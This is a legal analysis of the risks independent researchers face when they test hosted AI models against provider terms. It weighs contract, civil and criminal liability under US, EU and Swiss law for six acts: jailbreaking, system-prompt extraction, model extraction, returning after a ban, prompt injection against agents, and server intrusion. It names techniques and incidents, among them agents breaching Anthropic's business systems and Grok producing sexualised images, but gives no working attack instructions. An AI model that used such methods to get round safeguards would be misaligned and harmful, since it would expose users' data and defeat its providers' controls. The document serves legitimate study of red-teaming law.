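# Legal exposure of independent researchers who test AI models in breach of provider terms

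## What AI testers do and who can act against them

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. In computer security, a red team traditionally had the target's permission, but the term is used more loosely in AI. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who test released systems with or without the company's consent. Many of these outsiders are independent researchers, meaning they neither work for the company whose model they test nor have an agreement with it to do the testing.

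The company that runs a model and offers access to it (the provider) usually forbids much of this work in its terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. A researcher who does it anyway may lose the account, be sued or, at worst, be criminally charged. How likely each outcome is depends on what the researcher did and on whether the law of the United States, an EU member state or Switzerland applies.

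### How people reach a hosted model

Most of the leading models run on the provider's computers. A user opens an account, then types into a chat window or has a program send requests through an API (application programming interface), which identifies the account by a secret key. Some people use a model through another firm's product and never deal with the model's maker. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available through a website, an API and products such as the code editor Cursor (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026).

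The provider of a hosted model decides who can study it, because the model's answers normally appear only to account holders. Anyone can query a search engine or read a public social media post without an account. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are downloadable, researchers can attack it on their own machines without risking an account. Longpre and colleagues saw this as one reason Meta's Llama was popular among testers. Still, many researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use, most of which require a login.

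A provider can set limits in four places: the contract, the model, the filters around the model, and ordinary access controls. The contract includes a usage policy that lists forbidden purposes and outputs. It doesn't physically stop anyone, but a breach gives the provider grounds to close the account or sue. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found that all five providers they compared ban "platform abuse" in some form, often with wording about breaching guardrails or getting around a ban. The provider also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Filters are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and can block either. Access controls are the passwords, keys and permissions that determine who may enter a system or reach data.

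The most important legal distinction is between access controls and other safeguards. Unauthorized access, the core computer crime, means entering a system, or part of one, without the right to do so. Refusals and filters seem different because they affect what a user gets after logging in. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which makers of general-purpose models can sign, similarly lists filters and trained refusals under safety, and deals with unauthorized access and model theft under security. This classification is for risk management, and a court need not follow it. The distinction is also hard for testers to apply, because when a request fails, they often cannot tell whether the model, a filter or the chat window's own software stopped it.

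### Six test acts

The acts below run roughly from ordinary use of one's own account to plain intrusion. The letters stay the same throughout.

| Act | What the tester does | Limits crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Jailbreaks a model through the tester's own account: finds an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block | Contract; refusals or filters |
| B | Gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions | Contract; refusals or filters |
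| C | Extracts a model: sends queries in bulk to learn its inner properties or copy its abilities | Contract, often nothing else |
| D | Returns after a ban under a new account or a false name | Contract; the provider's checks at sign-up |
| E | Uses prompt injection to make an AI agent reveal another person's data | Contract; refusals or filters; the access control around that person's data |
| F | Enters the provider's servers with a stolen key or through a software bug | Access control; contract, if the tester has one |

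Jailbreaking (act A) is the simplest case because the tester has a valid login and works entirely within the kind of conversation the provider sells.

The hidden instructions in act B, called the system prompt, are text that the provider, or a firm building on its model, places before the user's first message to set the model's role and rules. Extracting them discloses confidential text, which raises questions of secrecy that a rude or dangerous answer does not. The degree of confidentiality varies. Signatories of the EU code, for instance, include the system prompt in the report they send to the EU's AI Office.

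Model extraction (act C) is odd because there may be nothing wrong with any single query. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats it as a problem of monitoring traffic, since each request is plausible and suspicion builds only over many of them. Extraction can also be cheap. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers recreated neural networks hosted by Microsoft, IBM, Google and others with over 80% accuracy, for less than $3. Those networks were far simpler than today's chatbots, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how outsiders later extracted part of a large language model in commercial use.

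Coming back after a ban (act D) is usually a way to continue testing rather than a test in itself. Longpre and colleagues recount how Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what the artist and a co-author called its "visual plagiarism problem". The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Once a tester has a new account, the login works normally, so the tester doesn't break through a technical barrier by using it. But the provider has told this particular person to stay out, and that may matter more than a general rule in the terms.

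In act E the target is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as reading mail or browsing the web for its user. The tester uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The agent already has the victim's permissions, so the tester can use them without logging in as the victim. Careful testers can avoid most of the trouble by using two accounts of their own, one as the attacker and one as the victim. Act E covers tests that don't take this precaution and expose someone else's real data.

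Act F is hacking in the everyday sense, and a person can commit it without accepting the terms. In a recent case that comes close, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It reached salary details and internal chat messages but no model weights or customer conversations, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules, and Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Even invited testers can therefore face disputes over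 whether the invitation covered what they did.

### Why outsiders test and why providers object

Providers test their own models, and some invite selected outsiders to test them before release. One argument for uninvited testing is that no internal team matches the range of people, languages and purposes involved once a model has millions of users. Outsiders have also found real problems. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses in less widely used languages, and ways to remove a model's safeguards using the provider's own customization tools.

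The rest of the argument is about trust. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) objects that companies advertise the safety of their models based on internal tests that outsiders cannot reproduce. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for outside evaluation.

Providers have their own reasons for restricting such testing, most obviously misuse, since a jailbreak works equally well for a researcher and a criminal. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) described a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok. A jailbreak can also force a provider to withdraw a product, at least temporarily. *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* (Reed, 2026) reported that the US government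 put export controls on two new Anthropic models after learning of a way to jailbreak one of them. Anthropic disagreed that the jailbreak justified the controls, but shut both models down because it had no other way to keep foreign nationals from using them.

Copying is another concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. This amounts to acts C and D on an industrial scale. User privacy is also a concern, especially for acts E and F, where a successful test may expose people who never agreed to take part.

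Stanford HAI suspects a less respectable motive, that companies fear having the flaws in their products exposed. That is probably true of some of them, but even a provider with nothing to hide could struggle to tell a researcher from a thief, because the two can look much the same in its logs. Asking people to identify themselves as researchers is only a partial solution, since Anthropic named educational accounts and security research programs among the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

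### Contract, civil claim and crime

Breaking the terms of service is primarily a matter between the user and the provider, which can close the account without going to court. By 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. A tester who goes through a reseller risks action by both companies. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* page, for example, warns that unapproved testing can lead to bans by both the provider and OpenRouter.

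This kind of enforcement can affect people by mistake. In the fall of 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost their accounts for "cyber abuse" although they were not testing the model. One of them had been reverse engineering Samsung smart TVs. According to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental".

A provider that wants to do more than close an account can sue for breach of contract. It can also sue under a statute that creates a right to sue. Such a claim doesn't require a contract, so third parties can bring one too, such as the person whose data leaked in act E. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), contains criminal prohibitions, but as Siva Kumar and colleagues explain, it also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation bring a private suit. Hacking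 accusations can also arise in other kinds of cases. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

Only the state can impose a criminal penalty, and a prosecutor normally decides whether to seek one. The provider reports what happened and hands over evidence. Some countries give the victim a larger role through prosecution on complaint, where the case goes ahead only if the victim asks for it. There is sometimes an exception where the public interest demands a prosecution.

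One act may create all three kinds of liability. A provider can promise not to bring its own claims, but that promise does not bind a prosecutor or an injured third party. In some countries, it can also be a crime, largely regardless of the provider's limits, to knowingly get a model to generate certain content, particularly certain images, even when the purpose is to show that the safeguards fail.

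### Security flaws and behavioral flaws

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports a security flaw in the way several providers protected their models' hidden reasoning. The researchers applied their method to reasoning data that other people had already published in encoded form, and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including passwords and API keys.

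A behavioral flaw is harmful, biased or false output that a model produces without anyone breaking into the system. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok asked it to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 sexualized images in under three weeks. The users typed their requests into a product that was open to them, without bypassing a login, and anyone who wanted to document the problem had to do much the same.

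Most existing protection dates from when "flaw" meant a security flaw. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced a policy against charging people for good-faith research, which is roughly testing done to find and fix flaws in a way that avoids harm. The policy's definition covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. Company programs also started with security. OpenAI began paying for security flaws in April 2023 and opened a separate program for safety problems in March 2026. By then it had rewarded 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The safety program excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms (OpenAI, 2026).

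The two categories overlap. Prompt injection exploits a model's behavior but may expose a stranger's private data. OpenAI accepts reports of such attacks under the safety program if they work at least half the time, and reserves the right to move reports between the two programs. A researcher whose legal protection depended on the category often could not know before starting which one applied.

### Safe harbors and disclosure

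A safe harbor is a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to punishment or a lawsuit. A legislature can write one into a statute, prosecutors can announce one as policy, and a company can promise not to bring its own claims. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal safe harbor that protects them from lawsuits and a technical one that protects them from account suspensions.

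The usual condition is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes later, often after 90 days. This can work well. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) appeared after its researchers had worked with the affected companies to put defenses in place. The reasoning-trace researchers also reported first, and afterwards their attacks no longer worked. But Green, who had reported the underlying weakness earlier, said the providers did not acknowledge any security implications.

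Researchers who report a flaw they found by breaking a provider's terms also reveal to the provider who broke them and how, usually with evidence. Anonymity would help, but when Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, only three allowed it.

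## What providers' terms of service forbid, and what a breach costs

Providers spread their rules on testing over several documents, so a tester first has to work out which ones apply. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, 2026, cover individual users of ChatGPT outside Europe. European users and API customers have separate terms. Individuals who use Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, which incorporate a usage policy. The current version of that policy, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on November 12, 2026, and also binds API customers and people who use Claude through a reseller or another firm's product.

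xAI, the maker of Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August 14, 2026, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) from October 27. People who use Grok inside the social network X fall under X's terms instead.

| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned | Banned without prior authorization | Banned without written consent or a place on an official red team |
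| Reverse engineering | Banned, as far as the law allows | Banned, as far as the law allows | Banned, as far as the law allows |
| Automated extraction | Banned | Banned for consumers, except through an API key or with permission | Banned |
| Training models on outputs | Banned if the models compete with OpenAI | Banned without prior authorization | Banned for competing models and products; distillation also banned |
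| Extra accounts | No specific clause, but sign-up details must be accurate | Banned for avoiding detection or returning after a ban | Anyone previously removed may not use the service |

Anthropic and SpaceXSI mention jailbreaking and prompt injection by name. OpenAI more broadly bans users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its terms of use contain no exception for research, although it makes some promises to researchers elsewhere.

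Google and Meta have had similar rules. Google's general terms of May 2024 banned jailbreaking and adversarial prompting outside Google's own safety and bug testing programs. Meta's September 2024 policy for its Llama 3.2 models banned intentionally circumventing safety measures. People can download those models, so the ban also covered tests on a researcher's own computer, which Meta would have trouble noticing.

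Some clauses go further than a tester might expect. Anthropic forbids consumers to use its services for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover a test whose results embarrass the company. A June 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, no longer in force, banned tools used to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" the service, so even measuring the model's performance could have been a breach.

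Anthropic's new policy also bans "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models, but the ban does not cover model research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

In early 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* let people circumvent safeguards with the company's "official blessing". The current policy requires official written consent, and SpaceXSI excludes comments by its employees from the agreement. Informal approval from an engineer therefore gives researchers little protection.

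### The 2024 audit and what has changed

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published a comparison of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company offered researchers special access, paid for reports of security flaws, or promised not to take legal action. They also checked whether each company explained how it enforced its rules, gave users reasons for its decisions, and let them appeal.

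All seven companies had usage policies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about how they enforced them. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they blocked something. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Cohere was unusual in allowing deliberate stress testing, as long as testers reported any prohibited outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack responsibly.

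The evidence on suspensions was more limited. Of the four companies known to have suspended testers, Midjourney did so most often, but the researchers withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They also acknowledged that their discussions with colleagues left out people who had decided not to do such research, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often testing leads to a ban or how many people the rules deter.

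Appeals processes are now easier to find. The audit could not identify one at Anthropic, but the company now has one, and SpaceXSI accepts appeals by email. Some bans have also become more explicit. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compared X's 2026 terms with those of 2024 and found that the newer terms add jailbreaking and prompt injection to their list of misuse.

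### Warnings, bans and lost work

The mildest responses to a breach are a warning and slowed or limited access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to use both, as well as to suspend users or terminate their access. The policy also states that triggering a filter does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. Repeated blocks could still attract attention, however.

Anthropic can end a consumer's access without notice if it believes the person has breached the terms, and it owes no refund for a subscription it ends for that reason. SpaceXSI can do the same at its "sole discretion", also generally without a refund. In both cases, it is up to the user to challenge the decision.

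Most appeals against account bans at Anthropic fail. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, the company received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. These totals don't separate researchers from spammers and fraudsters, so a researcher with a good explanation may have better odds. But with so many bans, it would be unwise to count on a careful individual review.

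Losing the account is the most serious consequence many researchers are likely to face, because they need it for other work. A ban over one jailbreak can interrupt an unrelated study, and Anthropic may delete a terminated account's data. At Google, the same account may hold a person's email and documents. A provider can also influence what researchers study without banning many of them. Longpre and colleagues reported that fear of repercussions pushes researchers toward safer topics, such as tests with text rather than more provocative images.

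### What a provider would have to prove

A provider that wants money for a breach has to bring a claim. OpenAI has agreed to try to settle most disputes with individual American users informally for up to 60 days, and then to take any that remain to private arbitration. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. SpaceXSI sends disputes to courts in Texas, and Anthropic sends them to courts in San Francisco.

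California law governs the American consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider suing for breach under that law must show that there was a contract, that it met its own obligations or was excused from them, that the tester broke the contract, and that the breach caused damage. The first three are usually easy to show, because the tester clicked to accept the terms, the provider supplied the service, and the tester's own paper may describe the jailbreak in detail.

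Damage is much harder to show. A jailbreak sent through a paid account uses roughly the same computing power as any other conversation, and the tester has already paid for it. The provider may spend a lot fixing the flaw, but the flaw existed before the test, and the provider would presumably want to fix it anyway. If criminals later use the published method, the provider has to show that its losses came from the tester's breach rather than the criminals' conduct. California allows nominal damages, a token sum, when a breach has caused no appreciable loss, but it does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

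A provider may be more tempted to sue over bad publicity, which can drive away customers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had scraped the site in breach of its terms, and sought millions of dollars for advertising it lost after the reports. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech and could not recover those losses as contract damages. X appealed. The judge's reasoning would help an AI tester whose report was accurate and embarrassing, but it came from a single trial court.

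Anthropic's terms require consumers who breach them to cover the company's resulting losses and reasonable attorneys' fees. California courts usually read such clauses as covering claims by third parties, not suits between the contracting parties, so Anthropic might not be able to recover its fees for suing a tester. OpenAI limits this kind of clause to businesses and organizations, and promises not to seek its fees in arbitration unless the user's claim is frivolous. A tester who wins could still have to pay their own lawyer.

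### What an injunction adds

An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. It suits a provider that cannot prove much financial loss but wants the testing to end. Disobeying it can bring fines or jail for contempt of court, so an injunction gives the provider's terms much more force.

A provider seeking an injunction normally has to show harm that money cannot repair, and the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Anthropic tries to shorten this process by having consumers agree in advance that a breach of its usage rules causes irreparable harm, and waive any demand that Anthropic prove actual damage. American courts often treat such concessions as evidence but not as binding, so a tester could still argue that a single reported jailbreak did no lasting harm. OpenAI exempts injunctions against "unauthorized use or abuse" from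 arbitration, so it can go directly to court for one.

A court order would more likely stop a researcher from testing further than from publishing, because American courts are very reluctant to restrain speech in advance.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs shows how these remedies can work together. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might leave. The case is best known for its rulings on hacking law, which initially favored hiQ. But in November 2022 a federal court in California found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who logged in under false identities. The following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. The parties agreed to these terms, so the sum is not evidence of what a court would have awarded. hiQ was also running a business on the data, so its case is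 a poor comparison for someone who tests a chatbot and reports a flaw.

One issue in the case was whether LinkedIn had tolerated the scraping for so long that it could no longer complain. The judge left this for trial, but the parties settled before it was decided. AI testers might make the same argument where enforcement has been lax. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, however, a delay in enforcing a rule does not waive it, so it would be risky for a tester to treat years of tolerance as permission.

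### When American law overrides the terms

Some contract clauses conflict with federal law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, X sued a company that scraped public posts and sold the data. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case. He held that copyright law overrode X's contract claims about copying and selling the posts, because X did not own the posts and was trying to create a private copyright system. The claims about access to X's systems failed because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed its servers.

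AI outputs present a similar case, because OpenAI and Anthropic assign users whatever rights they have in the outputs and so would also be trying to control the copying of material they don't own. But Anthropic's assignment depends on the user's compliance with the terms, so a tester in breach may not receive those rights. Many outputs may also have no copyright because they have no human author. Other American courts have been more willing to enforce contracts that restrict copying, so the Bright Data ruling gives testers an argument but doesn't settle the matter.

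The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 may help researchers publish their findings. It voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from reviewing a product or assessing its performance. A provider would therefore struggle to use a clause about reputational harm against an honest published assessment. The act protects the communication but does not give anyone a right to run the test behind it.

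### European and Swiss limits

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13) protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, business or profession. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. National courts must generally disregard such a term rather than replace it with a milder one.

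A hobbyist who tests models at home could qualify as a consumer, while a university researcher running the same tests for work probably would not. The distinction is not always clear. In *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), a case about where a consumer can sue, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private Facebook user did not lose consumer status by publishing books and giving lectures about his dispute with the company. Some national laws extend beyond consumers. Germany also reviews standard terms in contracts between businesses for fairness, although less strictly.

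These rules seem more useful against one-sided enforcement than against the ban on jailbreaking itself. A provider has an obvious reason to protect its safeguards, but would find it harder to justify closing a paid account for no reason and keeping the money. SpaceXSI seems to have written its European terms with this in mind. Its general terms let it cut off access for "no reason where permitted by applicable law", while the European version requires a "reasonable and valid basis". The European terms are also governed by Irish law, but consumers keep the mandatory protections of their home country.

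The Software Directive (2009/24) appears more promising. Under it, someone with a right to use a copy of a computer program may observe, study or test how the program works to determine its underlying ideas and principles, while doing things they are entitled to do, such as running it. A contract cannot take this right away. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the Court of Justice applied this right to a company that had used licensed software to study its functions and build a competing product.

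This right probably does not cover a hosted model, because the program runs on the provider's machines and the user never receives a copy. A court might also decide that model weights are data rather than a program. Even if the directive applied, finding out that a model gives dangerous answers may not count as determining its underlying ideas and principles. The directive's text fits a downloaded model better, since the tester at least has a copy.

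European terms leave a little room for reverse engineering. According to the terms tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI's EU terms contain the same bans as its American ones, and they ban reverse engineering only as far as the law allows. The ban on bypassing safeguards has no such limit. An archived European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which also covered Switzerland, also banned reverse engineering and building competing products.

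Article 8 of Switzerland's Unfair Competition Act treats standard terms as unfair if, contrary to good faith, they create a significant and unjustified imbalance to the detriment of consumers, so professional researchers again get little from it. Swiss courts also refuse to apply an unusual clause to a weaker or inexperienced party unless the other side drew attention to it. A jailbreaking ban would hardly count as unusual, since most large providers have one. A clause that waives proof of damage in advance, like the one in Anthropic's American terms, would be easier to attack.

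### Acts A to D

Jailbreaking a model through the tester's own account (act A) clearly breaches the terms of all three providers in the table unless the tester has permission. A suit for substantial damages looks weak if the tester reports the flaw and doesn't help others exploit it. The realistic risks are losing the account and, if the tester persists, perhaps an injunction.

Extracting hidden instructions (act B) is less clearly a breach. If the method gets past a refusal, the bans on bypassing safeguards apply. If the model reveals the text when asked, a provider would have to rely on a broader term, such as OpenAI's ban on trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services. The provider could claim that the disclosure helped a competitor, but it would need evidence that the instructions had commercial value and that someone used them.

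Model extraction (act C) exposes a tester to the most plausible claim for damages, because a copied model can take paying customers from the original. A researcher who measures a few of a model's internal properties and publishes the result is much less exposed than a company that sells a copy. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) banned "model extraction or stealing attacks" by name, but allowed customers to train some kinds of classifier on outputs if they did not distribute the classifiers. Releasing such a classifier could therefore breach the terms even though building it did not. The copyright argument from Bright Data is most useful for act C, but it addresses the copying of outputs and would not excuse bypassing rate limits.

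Returning after a ban (act D) is hard to defend against a contract claim. Anthropic forbids returning through a new account or someone else's, and SpaceXSI bars anyone it has previously removed. At OpenAI, a false name would breach the duty to register accurately, even without a specific clause on extra accounts. The provider's financial loss may be tiny if the tester pays for the new account. But a second account helps the provider argue that it needs an injunction because bans don't work, and hiQ, which involved false identities, suggests that a court would have little sympathy for the tester.

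## Unauthorized access under US law

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but a researcher who breaks a provider's terms may still risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 and later widened. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020) lists seven categories of conduct that the Act prohibits. The two most relevant to AI testers are obtaining information through unauthorized access and damaging a computer.

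To commit the access offense, a person must intentionally enter a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and get information as a result. The machine must also be a "protected computer". The last requirement is easy to meet. Courts treat practically any internet-connected computer as protected, and *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) notes that merely looking at data probably counts as obtaining it.

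SCC Online (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. Using a hosted model almost certainly meets this definition. "Without authorization" describes outsiders, who have no permission to use the computer at all, while "exceeds authorized access" describes insiders, who have some permission but obtain information they are not entitled to. A tester with a working account is an insider.

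### Van Buren and the gates

Courts used to disagree about whether the CFAA applied to people who used their authorized access for an improper purpose, which could include breaking terms of service. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four federal appeals courts that applied it in such cases and three that required the person to get past a technical barrier.

The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money. The request was part of an FBI sting. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, because his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 in his favor, as *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts.

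The majority in Van Buren v. United States described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which liability depends on whether a person can enter a computer and the particular area within it. Someone who can enter both does not commit a CFAA offense by doing so for a bad reason. Van Buren was entitled to see license plate records, so selling one broke his department's rules but did not violate the CFAA. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook.

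In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical limits count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies can count too. If contracts can create gates, the wording of a provider's terms matters. A ban on jailbreaking restricts how people use a service they may enter, so it resembles the rule that Van Buren broke. SpaceXSI's ban on use by anyone previously removed from the service is closer to a gate, because it controls who may enter. Providers could try to exploit this by rewriting their rules on use as rules on access, but a court might well look past the wording.

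### Research that only breaks the terms

Researchers have obtained one useful ruling of their own, in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. In March 2020 the judge found that the plan would not violate the CFAA, so he did not need to decide the constitutional question. He was concerned that if breaching a site's terms violated the CFAA, each website could in effect write its own criminal law.

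The researchers in *Sandvig* planned to lie about who they were but not to defeat any safeguard, so a jailbreaker can't fully rely on the case. It is also a trial court ruling that other judges need not follow. Still, it fits well with *Van Buren* and with the Justice Department's 2022 policy, quoted by Proskauer, against charging people with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a public web service.

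The hacking-law ruling in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* helps AI testers less. LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop copying public profiles and had tried to block it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, nevertheless concluded that hiQ was probably not accessing the site without authorization, because the profiles were open to everyone. Most hosted models require a login, so this reasoning seldom applies to them, though it could cover a chatbot that anyone can use without an account. It does not prevent a contract claim, as the later judgment against hiQ showed.

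### Is a refusal a gate?

A password is clearly a gate, but it is much less clear whether a refusal or filter is one. Most of the CFAA risk in acts A and B depends on that question.

Before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar and colleagues analyzed eight kinds of attack on machine learning systems. They correctly expected the Supreme Court to prefer the narrow reading of the access offense, under which six of the eight were not violations. These six included tricking a model into a wrong answer, copying it, and inferring private facts about its training data. In each case the attacker only sends queries and studies the answers, without getting past a technical barrier. The other two exploited ordinary software bugs or tampered with models that people were downloading.

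Their main example was an image recognition service, which labels whatever picture a user submits. A chatbot that declines some requests is a harder case. Three of the four researchers later returned to the subject in Albert et al. and were less confident that a tester with an account would be safe from liability. They found support in *Van Buren* for two different answers.

The first answer relies on passages in which the Court describes exceeding access as *entering* a forbidden area. A jailbreaker types only in the input box, which is open to every user, and gets the model to output restricted material. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, learning something confidential without entering the house.

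The second answer relies on the Court's statement that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information located in areas that are "off limits". This wording doesn't obviously require the person to enter those areas. If a filter is enough to put information off limits, extracting it through the input box could be an offense. Albert and colleagues call this reading plausible but not definitive.

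The best argument for treating filters as gates may be an analogy to an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary website field, such as a search box, and the server runs them. The field is open to everyone, yet Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, regards the attack as unauthorized access, so an open input box is not a complete defense. But SQL injection typically extracts records that the site keeps from the attacker, such as other customers' details, whereas a jailbroken model usually composes a new answer, and it is hard to say which area of the computer held that answer beforehand.

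Refusals also make poor gates because they are inconsistent. A password check gives a consistent result and distinguishes between people, whereas a model may refuse a question and then answer it when the same person rewords it. The person may not know whether the first refusal came from a safety rule or a misunderstanding. A criminal law should give people fair warning of what it prohibits. Courts also apply the rule of lenity, resolving serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A court would probably find that an ordinary jailbreak (act A) does not exceed authorized access, but no American court seems to have ruled on this.

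This could change if providers made their safeguards more like access controls. For example, if a company reserved a model's most advanced hacking abilities for customers whose identity it had checked, an unapproved user who tricked the model into providing them would be bypassing a limit on who may have access, which is much more like bypassing a password.

Revealing hidden instructions (act B) is somewhat riskier than act A. A system prompt is already stored before the tester asks for it, so it fits the phrase "information located in particular areas" better than a newly generated answer does. But the model processes the system prompt together with the user's message, so the two may not be in separate areas. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor under the CFAA and other laws over the alleged extraction of its system prompt.

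Albert and colleagues suggest that courts may need a theory of what a language model is. If it is merely a powerful database, it may have no separate areas inside it. They think this would widen liability, but under the gates test it seems more likely to narrow it, because a person allowed to query the only area has no off-limits area to enter.

Model extraction (act C) looks safer than act B under the access offense. A researcher who only sends permitted queries and analyzes the answers has not accessed anything new. Evading a query limit is less clearly safe, but such a limit controls how much someone uses the service, not who may use it. The risk rises if the researcher opens new accounts after a ban.

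### Returning after a ban

The leading case on revoked permission is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that let people view several social networks in one place. According to The Daily Signal, Power offered Facebook users $100 rewards in a campaign to advertise to their contacts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it, but Power carried on.

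The users had let Power into their accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could still revoke Power's access, and that Power acted without authorization when it continued to access Facebook after the letter. The court added that a breach of the terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorized.

Testing under a false name after a ban (act D) is riskier than jailbreaking a model with permission to use the service (act A). In act A, a prosecutor has to argue that the jailbreaker entered an area inside the model that was off limits. A banned tester may have no permission to use the service at all, in which case the prosecutor doesn't need that argument. The ban also makes it hard for the tester to claim they didn't know they lacked permission, and the false name looks like an attempt to hide.

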